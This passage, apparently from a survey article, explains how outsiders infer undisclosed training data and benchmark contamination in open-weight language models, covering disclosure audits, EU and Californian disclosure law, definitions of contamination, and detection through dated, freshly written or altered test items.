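# Inferring undisclosed training data from benchmark results

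## What open-weight developers release and what they withhold

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is for any stretch of text. Developers make one by using a very large body of text to adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. Many companies let anyone download the finished weights, but few publish the text. Outsiders therefore have to infer the training text from the model's behaviour, often starting with its results on public tests of knowledge, skill and opinion.

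An open-weight model is one whose weights can be downloaded, whether or not its training text is public. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A smaller group, including OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, also comes with its training text. Researchers use these open-data models to check whether a method for inferring training data gives the right answer.

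### Training stages, tests and kinds of access

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer collects web pages, books, code and scientific papers, often totaling trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

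Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes it on example conversations, trains it on judgements about which of two answers is better, and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for succeeding. A test question can enter the training data during pretraining, for example through a web crawl, or during post-training, for example through a set of practice problems. The finished assistant may give the same correct answer in both cases, which is one reason it is hard to infer its training data from its answers.

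A benchmark is a fixed public set of test items with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the share it gets right (guessing among the four options would give 25%). Because the questions are published on the web, anyone can rerun the test, but later web crawls can also pick them up.

Most detection methods work from something finer than right and wrong answers. At each position in a text the model gives every possible token a probability, and researchers take the logarithm. A token with probability 0.5 has a (natural) log-probability of −0.69; one with probability 0.01 has −4.61. Values near zero mean that the model found the token unsurprising. Adding them up gives the log-probability of a whole passage:

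log p(x₁ … xₙ) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Pretraining raises this sum for the text in the corpus. The model therefore tends to assign somewhat higher probability to passages from the corpus than to similar passages from elsewhere, though the difference may be too small to detect in a single passage.

Anyone with the weights can compute these numbers for any text. Some companies that keep their weights private still let customers read token probabilities, which is called grey-box access. With black-box access, customers see only the text the model produces. An open-weight release therefore gives outsiders about as much access to the model as they could want, but it does not include the corpus, and no known procedure recovers a whole corpus from the weights.

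### What developers disclose

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) measures how little documentation developers usually release with model weights. Islam and Zaman read the technical reports and other official documents for 41 model entries from 17 families, where an entry is one release or several variants that share documentation. They scored each entry on 24 yes-or-no criteria. Seven concern how the developer acquired its data, three how it processed the data, five the properties of the corpus, four the computing resources, three the training method, one derivation from other models, and one overlap between training data and tests. The scores cover only pretraining.

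The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 out of 24, and none scored above 10. Islam and Zaman class another 14 entries as open source, meaning that their developers also release training code and either the data or the means to rebuild it. These averaged 16.07, and none scored below 14. Publishing code and data both qualifies an entry as open source and earns it points, which accounts for some of the gap, so the breakdown by criterion is more informative.

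| Criterion | Open-weight entries meeting it (of 27) | Open-source entries meeting it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the corpus | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of each processing step | 14 | 14 |
| Methods of acquiring data | 5 | 14 |
| Shares of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Largest public datasets used | 1 | 8 |
| Shares of each domain (news, code and so on) | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |
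| Overlap with the tests reported | 0 | 0 |

Developers of open-weight models, in other words, usually disclose how much text they used and almost never what it was.

The criteria are strict, so a developer can score zero on one despite disclosing related information. For Llama 3.1, Meta published a split of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Islam and Zaman judged those categories too broad to count as domain composition. Meta also searched its corpus for eight-token sequences from major benchmarks and reported the results. It still failed the overlap criterion, which requires a figure for every capability test on which the developer reports a score, because it left some tests out. The open-source entries fail this criterion too, even though anyone with the data can run the comparison.

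An earlier study, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), applied a less strict standard to the flagship models of 30 developers, counting only results released before September 2024. A model passed if its training data was public, or if its developer had reported overlap in meaningful detail and with a clear method. Nine models passed, four of them (Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2) because their training data was open. The other five, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence, passed because their developers had published an analysis of overlap or, in Apple's case, an account of how it filtered out test items beforehand. The study did not grade these methods, which it describes as inconsistent, opaque and often not comprehensive. For the remaining 21 models, the public had benchmark scores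 but no adequate account of how many test questions were in the training data.

Documentation more often gets worse than better as a model family matures. Across 24 comparisons between one entry and the next in the same family, Islam and Zaman found 11 falls in score, six rises and seven ties. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6; V3 then scored 5, V3.2 scored 4 and V4-Flash scored 3. V3 no longer earned credit for describing its processing steps and their purpose, but gained a point for naming its hardware. V3.2 lost the hardware point. V4-Flash lost the point for stating whether the model derives from another one, a criterion that also covers distillation, meaning training on another model's outputs. V4-Flash's documentation still gives the size of the corpus, the stages of training and the objective of each stage, none of which would help anyone infer what the training data contained.

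Llama 1 scored 10 in the audit, Llama 2 scored 6 and Llama 3.1 scored 8, but with each release Meta disclosed less about where the training text came from. For Llama 1, Meta named seven sources and the share of training each supplied: the web archive Common Crawl 67%, C4 (a cleaned web dataset) 15%, GitHub, Wikipedia and books 4.5% each, scientific preprints 2.5% and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. Llama 1 is the only open-weight entry in the audit credited with identifying its largest public datasets. For Llama 2, Meta described the corpus only as a new mix of publicly available sources. Llama 3.1 regained the points for data processing and hardware, but its score for data acquisition fell to 0, from 2 for Llama 1 and 1 for Llama 2.

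A developer could lose a point without changing its recipe, because Islam and Zaman carried an earlier disclosure forward only where later documents expressly confirmed that it still applied. They do not claim that anyone withdrew documents or hid things on purpose. ChatGPT did the first round of coding, and both authors then checked every decision. The second author worked from existing records, so there is no measure of how well two independent readers would agree. The sample also leans towards models with a proper technical report. If that biases the open-weight average at all, it probably makes it too high.

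The audit's criteria come from a broader annual rating of companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and partners elsewhere, scores developers on 100 indicators that run from data to the effects of deployment. The mean for 13 companies in December 2025 was 41, down 17 points in a year. Meta fell by 29 points. DeepSeek, at 32, and Alibaba, at 26, entered the index with poor scores despite their open weights. The drop in the mean is partly due to changes in the indicators, several of which the team made harder. Scores from the same year are still comparable, and they show two groups of open developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the rating, reports an average of 81 for IBM and AI21 Labs and of 30 for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. None of the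 13 companies, open or closed, adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

### Why developers withhold data

Competition is the reason a developer has stated most plainly for withholding details of its training data. xAI, the maker of Grok, is suing to overturn a Californian disclosure law, and Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its complaint that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how such companies train their models. As a litigant, xAI has a strong incentive to overstate the harm, but regulators accept a milder version of the argument. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which sets out what developers must publish under the EU's AI Act, deliberately lets companies keep their precise data curation methods confidential.

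Outsiders most readily suspect that developers withhold their data sources because of copyright. Wan and colleagues note that litigation is advancing and that Anthropic settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A list of sources would help potential claimants, and the Commission says a main purpose of its summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. Legal exposure is therefore a likely cause of vague documentation, though for any particular company this is a guess.

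Another argument against disclosure is that it takes too much work. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) opposes a separate Californian bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they used, arguing that the information often does not exist and nobody can realistically obtain it. That seems a fair objection to listing individual works, but it is a weak reason to withhold the shares of broad sources. A developer has to set those shares anyway when it mixes the corpus, and Meta reported Llama 1's in seven numbers.

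### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content when they place a new model on the EU market. Older models have until 2 August 2027. Open-source models are not exempt. The EU could not enforce the requirement for the first year, and few providers complied. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries in an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal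 requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

The summary covers every stage of training, including post-training, but in coarse detail. For text, the developer ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It names each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data used for that type of content. For pages it crawled itself, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content (smaller firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer). For commercially licensed data, it has to state only that such data exists and whether it is text, images, audio or video. If it trained on the outputs of another model that is on the market, it names that model. The European Commission states that the template does not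 require the exact mix of sources.

A reader can learn from a developer's disclosures that a website was in the corpus without learning how much it contributed. These disclosures almost inevitably miss benchmarks, because a few thousand test questions make up far less than 3% of a modern corpus. A list of domains that includes GitHub also doesn't show whether the crawler took the file containing the answers.

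California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released from 2022 onwards, again with no general exemption for open weights. It calls for "a high-level summary of the datasets", according to the court ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the 12 topics that the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (ranges and estimates are allowed for datasets that keep changing), the kinds of data, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The statute sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

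A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while xAI's suit proceeds. The appeals court heard the company on 18 November and had not ruled by the end of that month, so the duty to disclose remains in force. The disclosures companies have posted so far are general. Popular AI says OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers who support the law told the appeals court that undisclosed training data can conceal benchmark contamination. They are right, but the law's 12 disclosure topics do not include overlap with tests.

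### What outsiders want to know

Someone comparing two models on a benchmark wants to know whether either was trained on the test questions, since a high score might then reflect memory more than skill. A hospital choosing a model wants to know whether the training data covered medicine in any depth or the model merely sounds as if it did. Publishers, and researchers who hope to build a comparable model, want to know which sources were used and in what proportion. Models' answers about politics and morals also have leanings that show up in surveys, and people affected by those answers may reasonably ask whose writing the leanings came from and how much of them the developer added in post-training.

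## What it means to say a benchmark was in the training data

Someone who says that a model was trained on a benchmark may mean that the corpus contained the file of test questions and answers, that it contained a few of the questions from a web forum, or only that the model was trained on many similar problems. Researchers use the terms inconsistently. *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2026) says contamination is "universally defined" as the inclusion of evaluation data in training data. But *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) reports that the field has no unified definition, and *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also found no universally accepted one.

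### Exposure, membership, contamination and composition

Exposure is the presence of a given text, or of its content in another form, in the training data. Tong and colleagues write it as a function of a model M and a text x. The function equals 1 if the model's corpus D_M holds some text x′ that matches x:

f(M, x) = 1 if b(x, x′) = 1 for some x′ in D_M, and 0 otherwise

Here b is a rule for deciding whether two texts count as the same. The exposed share of a benchmark D is the average over its items:

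share(D, M) = Σ f(M, x) / |D|, summed over every x in D

Under these definitions, a benchmark is exposed if at least one item matches the training data, and fully exposed only if every item does. An exposed MMLU could therefore have anywhere from one matching question to all 14,000. The formulas cover pretraining, but the definitions also work for post-training data.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) calls an individual text a member if it is in the training data and a non-member if it is not. Membership inference is the attempt to determine which texts in a list of candidates are members.

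Whether a benchmark counts as being in the training data depends on the matching rule. Most developers compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, words or characters. OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens when it checked Llama 3. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed that it is hard to find a single n that works. They trained small models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first 25 tokens. Then they deleted those passages from the corpus and trained a new model on what remained. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

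Some of the deleted passages had near-duplicates elsewhere in the corpus, some survived in shorter fragments, and some were predictable, such as a counting sequence. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that matched only part of a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. They could also fine-tune a model to reproduce a passage using data built to share no n-gram with it. A strict matching rule therefore misses text that the model has in effect learned, while a loose one counts common phrases as copies.

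Contamination means that a model's training data included a benchmark's own test items. In soft contamination, the training data included items that mean the same as test items but are worded differently.

A corpus's composition is the share of its tokens that comes from each language, subject or kind of source. One can infer almost nothing about contamination from it. At roughly 100 tokens a question, MMLU is 1.4 million tokens long, or about one part in seven million of a 10-trillion-token corpus. A developer could add or remove the entire test without visibly changing the composition. And a corpus that is one quarter mathematics may contain no questions from a given mathematics test.

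### Hard cases

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as any leak from the test set that gives a clue to the right answer for at least one item. This definition agrees with its rivals on the easy cases but differs on some harder ones.

| Text in the corpus | Under the definitions above | Under Palavalli and colleagues' definition |
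|---|---|---|
| A test item, word for word, with its answer | Contamination | Contamination |
| The question without its answer | Contamination, but only of the question | Not contamination |
| A paraphrase with the answer | Soft contamination | Contamination |
| A translation with the answer | Soft contamination | Contamination |
| A web page discussing the benchmark | Neither, unless it quotes test items | Not contamination, unless it gives away answers |
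| The benchmark's training split | Exposure to the benchmark, but not contamination | Not contamination |
| An equivalent problem that someone wrote independently | Soft contamination | Not contamination |

A model that has read a benchmark question many times without its answer may be able to recite the question and still not know the answer. Palavalli and colleagues expect such text to raise the model's score a little, since it makes the model familiar with the subject and style of the test. They make an exception for tests that only measure how well a model predicts a text, because there the question and the answer are the same thing.

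A web page that describes a benchmark's format and scoring teaches the model only what the task looks like. If the page prints two sample questions with answers, only those two items are contaminated. The training split is a separate set of questions that many benchmark authors publish for developers to train on. Using it breaks no rule, but it generally raises the score, so comparing a model that trained on it with one that didn't is not a fair test of general ability.

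The definitions disagree mainly about problems that were written independently of the benchmark. MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere. Many programmers have written that function without having heard of MBPP, so their code didn't leak from the benchmark, but a model trained on it has already seen the solution. Palavalli and colleagues' definition suits a reader who wants to know whether a developer let the test set slip into the corpus, while the broader one is needed to judge whether the score reflects an ability to solve new problems.

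### Soft contamination in an open corpus

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use the broader definition. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. To see how common such duplicates are in the training data of Olmo 3, AI2's open-data model, they searched a 1% sample of its pretraining text and all of its post-training text, around 260 gigabytes.

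They converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test item, they retrieved close matches from each of five training datasets, typically 100 per dataset, and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify whether each match was a duplicate.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, as did 76% of the problems examined from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. One of the reinforcement learning datasets also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed that error. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries.

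Standard decontamination filters would have removed few of the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the published procedures for several well-known models on the duplicate pairs they had found. No single procedure removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, and all the procedures together removed 11% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

The CodeForces figure depends on how thorough the search is. Only 28% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match. The judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that the researchers had labelled as non-duplicates, and with hundreds of candidates per problem, one wrong acceptance is enough to count a problem as duplicated, so they had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs. But the judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, and the researchers did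 not search 99% of the pretraining text. Spiesberger and colleagues are probably right to regard their figures as lower bounds.

The kind of duplicate matters more than the exact percentage. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differed and only the underlying algorithm was the same. Near-verbatim restatements made up 15% of the CodeForces pairs and 2% of the MBPP pairs. For MBPP, a 100% rate mostly means that a large collection of code contains basic programming exercises, which would be hard to avoid.

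To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues then split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether it had gained a broader skill.

| Fine-tuning data | Trained-on half (%) | Held-out half (%) | Related benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
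| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: heavily altered duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: alternative solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Judging by the search, only the held-out MuSR items were new to Olmo 3. The model had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic and on duplicates of everything in MBPP. Its score on the held-out half of MuSR rose by more than 20 points, as much as on the half it had trained on, while its score on the related benchmark stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark, including questions it has never seen, without getting better at the wider skill.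 The flat score is weak evidence that the wider skill didn't improve, since Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related benchmark throughout.

Olmo 3 may instead have improved on MuSR by learning a good method for this type of puzzle from a better solver, which would be less worrying. The fine-tuning examples included worked reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, which scores about 92% on MuSR, and reasoning from a weaker model produced smaller gains. The researchers also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate corpus texts closest to MuSR, and its score barely changed. But none of those texts was much like MuSR, so this check can't separate the effect of training on duplicates of test items from the effect of training on new puzzles of the same type.

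Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate, with four for each of 125 items in a set of 10,000. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the held-out half was higher than in a clean run by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B, and by 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B. The Olmo 3 result is the least reliable because there was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean run got worse. The rate is realistic for simple coding exercises but not obviously for murder mysteries, which had no duplicates in the real corpus.

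A model can do much better on a question when its training data included other questions from the same test, even if the data included no version of that question. These held-out gains make it harder for outsiders to infer from a model's results which questions it was trained on.

### Test items in another language

Training on a translated test can raise a model's score on the original, even though the two share almost no wording. Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B on test sets translated into seven languages, then gave them the original English tests. Llama 3's score on MMLU rose from 64% to 81% after training on the Spanish version and to 65% after training on the German one, compared with 98% after training on the English original. Its score on MathQA, a mathematics test, rose from 42% to between 82% and 95%, depending on the language. But training on a Korean translation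 of ARC-Challenge, a science test, lowered its score from 61% to 46%, possibly because Llama 3 8B had translated the test badly.

These results led Yao and colleagues to define contamination by its effect. They count a model as contaminated if it has acquired knowledge of the test data that does not generalize, whatever form the data took in training. This definition covers translations, but it makes the effect of training part of what contamination means, so two models could train on the same text and only one would count as contaminated.

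In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on English training data plus Arabic translations of 0, 10, 50 or 100% of the evaluation items. English MMLU scores rose with each increase in that share in all four models. Mistral 7B went from 57.7% to 58.0%, 60.0% and 69.0%, with most of the gain coming between 50% and 100%. Llama 3.2 1B rose by 10 points, Gemma 3 1B by 6 and Qwen3 1.7B by 3. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing and ended barely above it.

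On XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, three models' scores rose, but Mistral's fell from 0.30 to 0.11. Two detection methods that look for memorized English wording mostly missed the exposure.

Because Abbas and colleagues added the Arabic items to a fixed English set, models with more exposure to those items also had more training. They held no test items back, so some of the rise could come from extra practice at multiple-choice questions. Practice is a less plausible explanation for the jump to 95% on MathQA in the earlier study. Together, the two studies are good evidence that content can carry over between languages, but both used deliberate, concentrated fine-tuning. A few translated questions scattered through trillions of tokens may have a much smaller effect.

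### From a model's behaviour to its training data

To infer exposure in a closed corpus, an outsider has to rely on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Exposure to the benchmark changes how a model behaves.
2. The outsider can measure that change.
3. Nothing else explains the measured behaviour as well as exposure does.
4. The model was therefore probably exposed.

The experiments support the claim that exposure changes behaviour, but only for some kinds and amounts of exposure. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles, for instance, had almost no effect. If weak exposure leaves no trace, finding none doesn't show that the corpus was clean.

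Measurement is harder for outsiders than for the researchers in these studies, who could compare an exposed model with an otherwise identical clean one. Outsiders have only the released model and must estimate how a clean version would have performed, usually from other models, other tests or rewritten questions. The result also depends on the measurement used. Arabic training raised Mistral's MMLU score by 11 points, but the English memory tests detected little or no trace of it.

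The premise about rival explanations is the weakest, because many different corpora can lead to the same score. A test with 500 questions has only 501 possible scores, and the number of possible corpora is practically unlimited. Suppose a model has memorized a fraction c of the answers and gets the remaining questions right at a rate s, its actual skill. Then:

score = c + (1 − c) × s

A benchmark score alone is not enough to determine how many of the answers a model has memorized. A model will score 70% if it has memorized none of the answers and can solve 70% of the questions, if it has memorized a quarter and can solve 60% of the rest, or if it has memorized half and can solve 40% of the rest.

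The same thing happens in real training runs. Palavalli and colleagues continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, on either test items or an equal number of other items from the same source, then fine-tuned both versions on the training split. On summarization tasks, the other items mostly helped about as much as the test items. In the realistic-dose experiment, Qwen3.5-9B scored 75.0% on the held-out half of MuSR after training on exact copies and 74.7% after training on semantic duplicates. The pattern of right and wrong answers would help in that case, since the model trained on exact copies also scored 100% on the half it had trained on, but an outsider would need to know which items were in each half.

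Since no single result settles the matter, the conclusion has to be a probability. Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% belief that a benchmark was in the corpus. A detection test gives a positive result for 70% of exposed benchmarks (its true positive rate, or power) and for 10% of unexposed ones (its false positive rate). After a positive result, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(exposed | positive) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75

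If the false positive rate is really 40%, the denominator grows to 0.49 and the probability of exposure drops to 0.43. Exposure goes from likely to less likely than not, even though the test result and its power haven't changed. Something as simple as a difference in age between the suspect texts and the comparison texts can cause false positives.

A negative result from the better test lowers the probability only from 30% to 12.5%, because the test misses three exposed benchmarks in ten. Positive results from two tests with these error rates would raise it from 30% to 95% if their errors are independent. If both tests react to the same irrelevant feature of the text, the second result adds very little evidence.

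The calculation also needs one fixed definition of "exposed". If it means a verbatim copy, the starting probability is zero for a benchmark written after the model's release. If it includes any equivalent problem, the starting probability for MBPP is close to one for any model trained on a lot of code, and testing is hardly worthwhile. The test's power also depends on the definition. A test that finds 70% of verbatim copies may flag a translated benchmark no more often than an unseen one, in which case a positive result leaves the outsider's probability at its starting value of 30%. The error rates have to come from models whose training data researchers can inspect or control, and outsiders can only assume that the same rates apply to a larger model trained on different text.

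## Unexpected scores as evidence of training on a test

A model that has trained on the questions of a public test should do better on that test than on a comparable one it cannot have seen. Outsiders can look for this gap using only scores, even when a model's weights are private, but they need some idea of what score to expect. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* a single dimension of general capability dominates the scores. A model that scores far above its usual level on one public test therefore stands out. But the main pattern that remains after accounting for general capability is one Epoch AI nicknamed "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models, so a developer's models can have their own profile of strengths without having trained on the test.

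A gap between the two scores has several possible sources:

public score − fresh score = exposure + difference in difficulty + difference in practice + chance

Practice here means training on tasks of the same type, which breaks no rule. Developers also choose which scores to publish and under what settings. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies publish coding results with very little information about the prompts, tools and sampling behind them. If someone compares such a score with their own run on a new test, the difference may only reflect the developer's choice of settings. Most of the studies below avoided this problem by running both tests with the same settings.

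### Problems dated before and after the training cutoff

A model can't have trained on a problem written after its developer collected the training data. Programming contests are useful here because they keep producing new problems with known dates. In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the programmer Horace He tested it on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces. GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. OpenAI had said that most of the training data ended in September 2021.

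Luck is not a plausible explanation. If a model solves ten of 20 equally hard problems at random, the chance that they are exactly the ten old ones is 1 in 184,756. A difference in difficulty is harder to rule out, because contest writers try not to repeat themselves, so a recent "easy" problem may need a less familiar trick. People had also spent years publishing solutions, explanations and imitations of the old problems. GPT-4 could have learned from those even if the problem statements were missing from its training data.

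Testing models with different training cutoffs on the same dated problems is a good way to separate exposure from difficulty. Each model's score should fall at its own cutoff if exposure is responsible, but all the scores should fall at the same date if the later problems are simply harder. Outsiders can use LiveCodeBench, which continually adds programming problems, and LiveBench, which draws on recent questions from a wider range of subjects. The method relies on an accurate cutoff, but the date usually comes from the developer and may describe only pretraining. If post-training used later data, the model may have trained on some problems dated after its stated cutoff, and the drop in its score will understate the effect of exposure.

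### Freshly written twins of a benchmark

Another approach is to write a new test that matches the old one as closely as possible. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a matching test, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They showed human annotators three GSM8K problems at a time and asked for new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem whose answers didn't match. Further checks, and a final cut to match the magnitude of GSM8K's answers, left 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems.

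People could barely tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. When asked to find the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on it. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about equally well on both tests. For a model that gets around 70% right, the sampling margin of error for the difference between tests of this size is roughly 3.6 points either way. An 8-point drop is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but a 2-point drop in a single model could easily be chance.

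Problems that are equally hard for people might not be equally hard for models. As a control, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on GSM8K and GSM1k. But both models solve so few problems of this kind that a difference in difficulty would hardly have affected their scores. The Claude models are a better control because they did slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which would be odd if the new problems were harder for models.

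Exposure probably explains only part of the drops. Models with larger drops tended to give the GSM8K test questions higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Llemma, a mathematics model with published training data, had a few GSM8K problems in its corpus and almost no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company removed test questions from the training data of its largest model alone. Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. If so, the lack of a drop is poor evidence that a capable model's training data didn't include the test.

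Selection can also create a gap even when no model has seen the test questions. Suppose 1,000 models would each get 70% right in the long run, and someone tests them all on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The top scorer will get about 74% by luck, then around 70% on a new test. Zhang and colleagues found that several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k. The same thing can happen with training methods. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that when a whole field keeps the techniques that raise a popular benchmark, the techniques gradually overfit it, even if every developer acts in good faith.

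More recent projects have language models write the fresh questions, which makes it easy to produce a new set for each comparison. *CoEval* (2026) fine-tuned a tiny model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorize 200 public science questions. It outranked the far more capable GPT-4o mini on those questions, but not on 100 fresh ones. This is an extreme case, and a test that detects it may still miss a model trained on each question once or twice.

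### Altered items

A developer can delete the test questions that overlap with the training corpus and score the model on the rest. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that this changed most scores by less than 2.5 points. Outsiders don't know which questions to delete, but they can alter all of them.

The simplest change is to shuffle the answer options. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Gupta and colleagues that this can lower accuracy on MMLU by up to 13%. A model that had memorized the letter of each answer would lose points, but a model that had never seen MMLU might too if it tends to pick the first option when unsure. This tendency is especially strong in small models.

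Gavin Lo and Justin Lo made more substantial changes for MaxxBench, a test of coding agents (models that use tools to work through software tasks). They took 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on both versions under the same setup. On the modified tasks, scores fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

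Qin and colleagues take these drops as a sign of optimizing for the benchmark, which they distinguish from training on its test items. Even that conclusion needs a control, because they had no model known to be unexposed to the benchmark, and the altered tasks may just be harder or the new tests stricter. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added more demanding tests to SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, and the top five agents' scores on the same tasks fell by an average of 14.56 points, about as much as the MaxxBench drops.

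An agent may also find the answer during the test. Cursor, which makes coding tools, points out that agents with internet access or a project's full history can look up the known fix for an old bug. They would lose that help on an altered task, so their scores would drop even if the original was never in their training data. More than one of these problems can affect the same benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives both leaked training data and flawed tests as reasons for dropping a benchmark the company had published itself.

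### The effect of exposure on its own

In these comparisons, nobody outside the developer knows whether the model saw the test. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) instead controlled the exposure and measured its effect on the score. It used 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task had a missing value, four candidates for it and an arbitrary key. Only a private table linked each key to the right value, so a model that hadn't seen the table had to guess. Singh ran all four candidates beforehand to confirm that exactly one passed every hidden test.

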